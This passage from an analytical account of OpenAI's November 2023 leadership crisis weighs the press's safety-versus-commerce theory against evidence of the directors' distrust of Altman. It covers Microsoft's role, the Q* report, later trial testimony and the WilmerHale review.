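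Microsoft's offer was real, with legal papers and a budget behind it, but it was also a bargaining position. "Plan b" in Altman's texts almost certainly meant the move to Microsoft, and if so, he and Nadella both regarded it as second best while Nadella was announcing it with excitement. The offer made the employees' letter credible by giving them somewhere to go, and it let Nadella press for changes to a board on which Microsoft had no seat. Zilis, the former director, testified that Nadella's remark at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them" had struck her as "terrifying" (Robertson and colleagues).

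### The announcement of Altman's return

OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return as chief executive, with Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo as the board. Microsoft updated its page at 10:15 p.m., this time putting Altman's statement before Nadella's. Altman wrote that everything he had done in the past few days had been "in service of keeping this team and its mission together", and that when he decided to join Microsoft, it was clear that this was "the best path for me and the team". With the new board and "satya's support", he was looking forward to returning to OpenAI. Nadella said he was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board" and that Altman and Brockman had agreed with him that they had a key role to play in OpenAI's future.

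That page did not show how involved Nadella had been in those changes. That day, he and his colleagues had discussed possible directors with Altman by text. Nadella testified that he objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI, GeekWire reported. He also said that OpenAI's board was free to ignore his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion. The board did have that legal right, but Altman had asked the Microsoft executives about the final proposal, "can you guys live with it?"

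The outcome fell short of what the staff had demanded. In their letter, they had called for every director to go, but D'Angelo kept his seat. Taylor, whom they had suggested, became chairman. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman also had to accept an investigation. Smith warned him by text that his future would be in the hands of Summers, whom he considered "mercurial", and Altman answered, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". Altman's public post that night did not mention the investigation. Meyer (2023) mentioned it in the second sentence of his column the next morning, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

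## Was it a fight between safety and commerce, as the press reported?

The board's statement explained very little, so reporters looked for a cause themselves. By Friday night the leading theory was that Altman wanted to build and sell AI quickly, while Sutskever and the other directors wanted to move more carefully. Later evidence supports part of this. OpenAI's employees did argue about safety, and some of the directors' complaints concerned safety procedures. But former directors testified that they had fired Altman mainly because they could not rely on what he told them, which is close to the board's original statement.

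### How the theory spread

The first stories stayed close to the statement. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman for lack of candor with company* (2023), which combined NPR and Associated Press reporting, called Altman's exit "mostly unexplained". It quoted Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who guessed, more accurately than most later accounts, that the problem was "the individual in question" and had little to do with the technology or the business.

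The safety theory came from The Information that evening. People with knowledge of the situation told the publication that employees had argued about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. The Information also had a transcript of the afternoon's staff meeting, where at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". It reported that, to some employees, the question implied that Sutskever may have thought Altman was commercializing the technology too fast. The question is weak evidence for that, since people can stage a coup for any reason. The reporting established that employees had disagreed about safety before the dismissal, but not that their disagreement had led the directors to act.

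The theory was still reasonable. Sutskever was responsible for limiting the harm that OpenAI's systems might do to society, and Altman was the public face of its fastest-growing product. Altman had described the company's factions as "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff, which The Atlantic later obtained.

On Sunday a second possible cause appeared. Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), a Bloomberg report, revealed that Altman had been trying to raise billions of dollars for a chip company, code-named Tigris, that would compete with Nvidia. He was also seeking money for a hardware device he was developing with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer. He urged investors who could not get into OpenAI's coming share sale to consider these ventures instead.

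Bloomberg tied the chip venture to the safety theory through one unnamed person, who said the board and Altman had differed over AI safety, the speed of development and commercialization. Bloomberg also reported that Altman's side ventures had further strained the relationship. The chip company could have worried the directors for another reason, which is that Altman would have been selling chips to the company he ran. People familiar with the plan said the chips would have lowered OpenAI's costs. Bloomberg did not report whether Altman had told the directors about his fundraising. His disclosure would have mattered more to a board that accused him of a lack of candor.

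By Monday, Meyer was suggesting that the cause of Altman's firing was the chip venture "and/or" a disagreement over safety, though he admitted that it was unclear. He also quoted Shear, who denied that there had been any specific disagreement on safety and said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for "commercializing our awesome models". Shear had good reason to reassure customers and staff, and the word "specific" did not rule out a broader disagreement. But he was speaking under his own name and had just accepted a job from the directors.

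His denial did little to displace the theory. Harihar, writing for communications professionals that week, attributed the firing to the board's "still-vague AI governance concerns" and Altman's "for-profit commercialization push". He mentioned the cause only in passing, as something his readers already knew.

### The Q* report

The most dramatic version of the safety theory appeared on Wednesday 22 November, after Altman's return. According to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. The discovery was connected to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-Star"), whose model could solve certain math problems at the level of a grade-school student. Some people at OpenAI saw even this as a step toward artificial general intelligence, because math problems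 have one right answer.

Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and acknowledged that its reporters had not seen the letter, that the researchers who wrote it had not responded, and that the sources did not specify the safety concerns in it. The sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances, which included worries about commercializing advances before understanding the consequences.

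An earlier version of the Reuters report seems to have gone further. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) quotes Reuters as reporting that Murati had told employees the letter "precipitated the board's actions". In the text newspapers carried later, Murati's message only acknowledged the project and a letter to the board. OpenAI disputed even that account, and its spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, told The Verge that Murati had described the media reports to staff but "did not comment on the accuracy of the information".

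Bolton commented on Murati's message but did not say whether a letter existed. The Verge reported a stronger denial from one unnamed person, who said the board never received such a letter and research progress played no part in the firing. An OpenAI spokesperson later told The Atlantic on the record that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's actions.

Other outlets handled the conflicting accounts differently. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, repeated the Reuters account and wrote that a breakthrough "may have contributed" to the ouster. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) reported both versions and said it was unclear whether anyone had written the letter, but its headline favored the Reuters version. 9to5Mac noted that the denial came from "just one person"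 and found the Reuters explanation plausible. Reuters had two anonymous sources and the denial had one, so outsiders had no good way to tell which account was right.

Q* was a real project, and researchers may well have worried about it, but it seems to have played a small role at most in Altman's dismissal. The directors later testified about his conduct, which a letter about a research result would do little to explain.

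### What reporters had to go on

The table compares six stories from that week. They are a small selection from American outlets and news agencies, so they can't show how the press as a whole covered the dismissal.

| Date (2023) | Story | Cause given | Sources for the cause | Use of "coup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Nov | Michigan Public (NPR and Associated Press) | Lack of candor, with no details | The board's statement; a named analyst's guess | None |
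| 17 Nov | The Information | Arguments among staff over safety | Unnamed people; a transcript of the staff meeting | In employees' questions |
| 18–19 Nov | Oreskovic (Fortune) | Unclear | The board's statement; Lightcap's memo | In the headline, within quotation marks |
| 19 Nov | Fortune (Bloomberg) | Differences over safety, speed and commercialization; side ventures | One unnamed person for the differences | None |
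| 20 Nov | Meyer (Fortune) | Unclear; perhaps the chip venture, safety or both | None named, except Shear's denial | None |
| 22 Nov | Reuters | The Q* letter, among other grievances | Two unnamed people | None |

In these six stories, the claim that the board had fired Altman over safety came only from unnamed people. The two executives who addressed it on the record, Lightcap and Shear, both rejected it. Neither was a director, and both were trying to keep the company together, but reporters still had weaker evidence for the theory than its popularity suggested.

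People described the firing as a "coup" less often at the time than the word's later use might suggest, and the word came partly from inside OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." That account is secondhand, and employees may have come up with the word on their own, since some used it within hours. Sutskever rejected it at the staff meeting. It was also a poor description of the board's legal position, because the bylaws let a majority of directors do what these four had done. But calling the firing a coup implied that Altman was the rightful leader before anyone had heard the case against him.

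### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's executives were working on their own explanation that weekend. Frank Shaw, the communications chief, reportedly proposed working with OpenAI on stories that would set a "clear narrative". On Sunday morning Scott, the chief technology officer, replied to Shaw, Nadella, Smith and Hood, offering to help with "our best understanding of what was going on". In the part of the email that Internal Tech Emails published, he wrote that Sutskever and Altman had been clashing more and more, over several different things.

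One issue was computing power, because OpenAI's researchers and product teams needed the same scarce chips. *Why Sam Altman was fired*, an Indian trade site's account of the email, sums up the conflict as a fight over "who got the GPUs", the processors that train and run AI models. Scott's other main issue was the promotion of one of Sutskever's colleagues. The colleague was almost certainly Pachocki, the head of research, who had resigned on Friday in support of Altman.

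Scott's explanation deserves some weight because he gave it privately, within two days of the firing. But he was an outsider who favored Altman, and he was helping a communications chief who wanted something to tell the press. Resentment over chips and a promotion could help explain Sutskever's vote. It does much less to explain the votes of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who did not work at OpenAI.

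It is unclear whether anything came of Shaw's plan. In his Bloomberg interview on Monday, Nadella cited only a breakdown in communications. Fortune (2023) described him that day as reportedly "livid and blindsided", which showed how Microsoft felt about the firing but not why it happened. None of the six stories in the table mentions Pachocki's promotion or a fight over chips inside OpenAI. Shaw may have dropped the idea once Microsoft had job offers to announce, or the later emails may not be among those Musk's lawyers filed.

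### Safety, trust and rivalry

The press theory combined two easily confused claims. One is that Altman and the directors disagreed about safety policy, such as how much to test a model or how quickly to release it. The other is that the directors didn't believe what Altman told them, about safety or anything else. In his email, Scott raised personal rivalry as another possibility.

Some evidence suggests a policy dispute. McCauley testified that directors increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he found this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman and at one point supported asking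 her to leave the board. His willingness to see her go, a month before they fired Altman together, complicates the picture of the two as allies in a safety camp.

The evidence of distrust is much stronger. Toner told the jury about a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", CBS News reported. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and were hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. Murati, who had wanted Altman to stay, complained of him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying, "undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another".

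One of the specific complaints shows how closely trust and safety were connected. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. The directors' complaint was that Altman had given them the wrong facts, rather than that they disagreed with him about releasing all three. A board can't oversee safety if it doesn't know what its own committees have decided.

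The other complaint concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided that a new model didn't need to go through it, as Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported. The same incident is in Sutskever's memo, and McCauley raised it at trial, according to The Next Web. (That story places it at a launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model in India, which may combine two separate incidents.)

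At least two of the three witnesses were relying on the same source, which weakens the corroboration. Sutskever testified that his information came from Murati and that he had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in question. When he testified, he still didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He also hadn't contacted other people named in the memo, because "it didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors' distrust was plainly sincere, but they had not checked every incident behind it.

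Personal rivalry is harder to separate out. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That could mean he held a grudge, or that he had reached a firm conclusion and lacked the votes. The Pachocki episode is similarly ambiguous. Scott saw a conflict over a colleague's promotion, while Sutskever's memo listed the episode under lying, and Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Both descriptions may be accurate. If Altman gave the two scientists different ideas about who was in charge, he would have made them rivals and given at least one a reason to distrust him.

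Complaints about Altman's management don't fit neatly under any of these headings. Toner said on the podcast in 2024 that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and given the board screenshots of what they called lying and manipulation. Reporters working from the safety theory in November 2023 had little reason to look for such complaints.

All of these witnesses have interests. Toner and McCauley were defending the decision that led to the loss of their board seats. Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies, though Sutskever also still had a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, so hurting the company could have cost him money. Former employees' silence is weak evidence as well. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened to take departing staff's vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said OpenAI had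 never taken anyone's equity back, but until May 2024 people who might have supported the directors had a financial reason to keep quiet.

Altman denies that he was dishonest. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled people. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reported. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported, but it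 was deciding Musk's claims about the company's conversion to a business and did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with his directors.

### The WilmerHale review

The only formal inquiry into the dismissal took place before any of this testimony. Shear had promised on his first full day to hire an independent investigator who would report within 30 days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but he was out of the job by the next night. The new board hired WilmerHale instead, and OpenAI announced the results in March 2024, along with Altman's return to the board.

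*OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman and Adds Three Other Directors* reported that the board said WilmerHale's review had exonerated Altman. The published findings were more limited. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to safety concerns, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Directors can have good reasons to stop trusting a chief executive whose conduct doesn't oblige them to fire him, so this finding is compatible with much of what Toner and McCauley later said.

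OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review but not a full report. The summary is decent evidence of what the lawyers concluded, because WilmerHale and the people it interviewed would have known if OpenAI had misstated the outcome. It is much weaker evidence that the conclusions were right, because readers can't see which incidents the lawyers examined, whether they believed Altman or Toner about the safety committee, or what conduct they thought would have required Altman's removal. Sutskever confirmed that the lawyers had interviewed him. He had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, but said he was too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

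The new board also had an interest in the result. Its members had taken their seats under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding against him would have reopened the crisis. But one of them, D'Angelo, had voted to fire him. The summary is most convincing on the cause of the dismissal, because Toner, who had good reason to dispute OpenAI's version, also said it was about trust. She and OpenAI still disagree about whether Altman deserved that distrust, and the summary includes too little of the evidence to settle the question.
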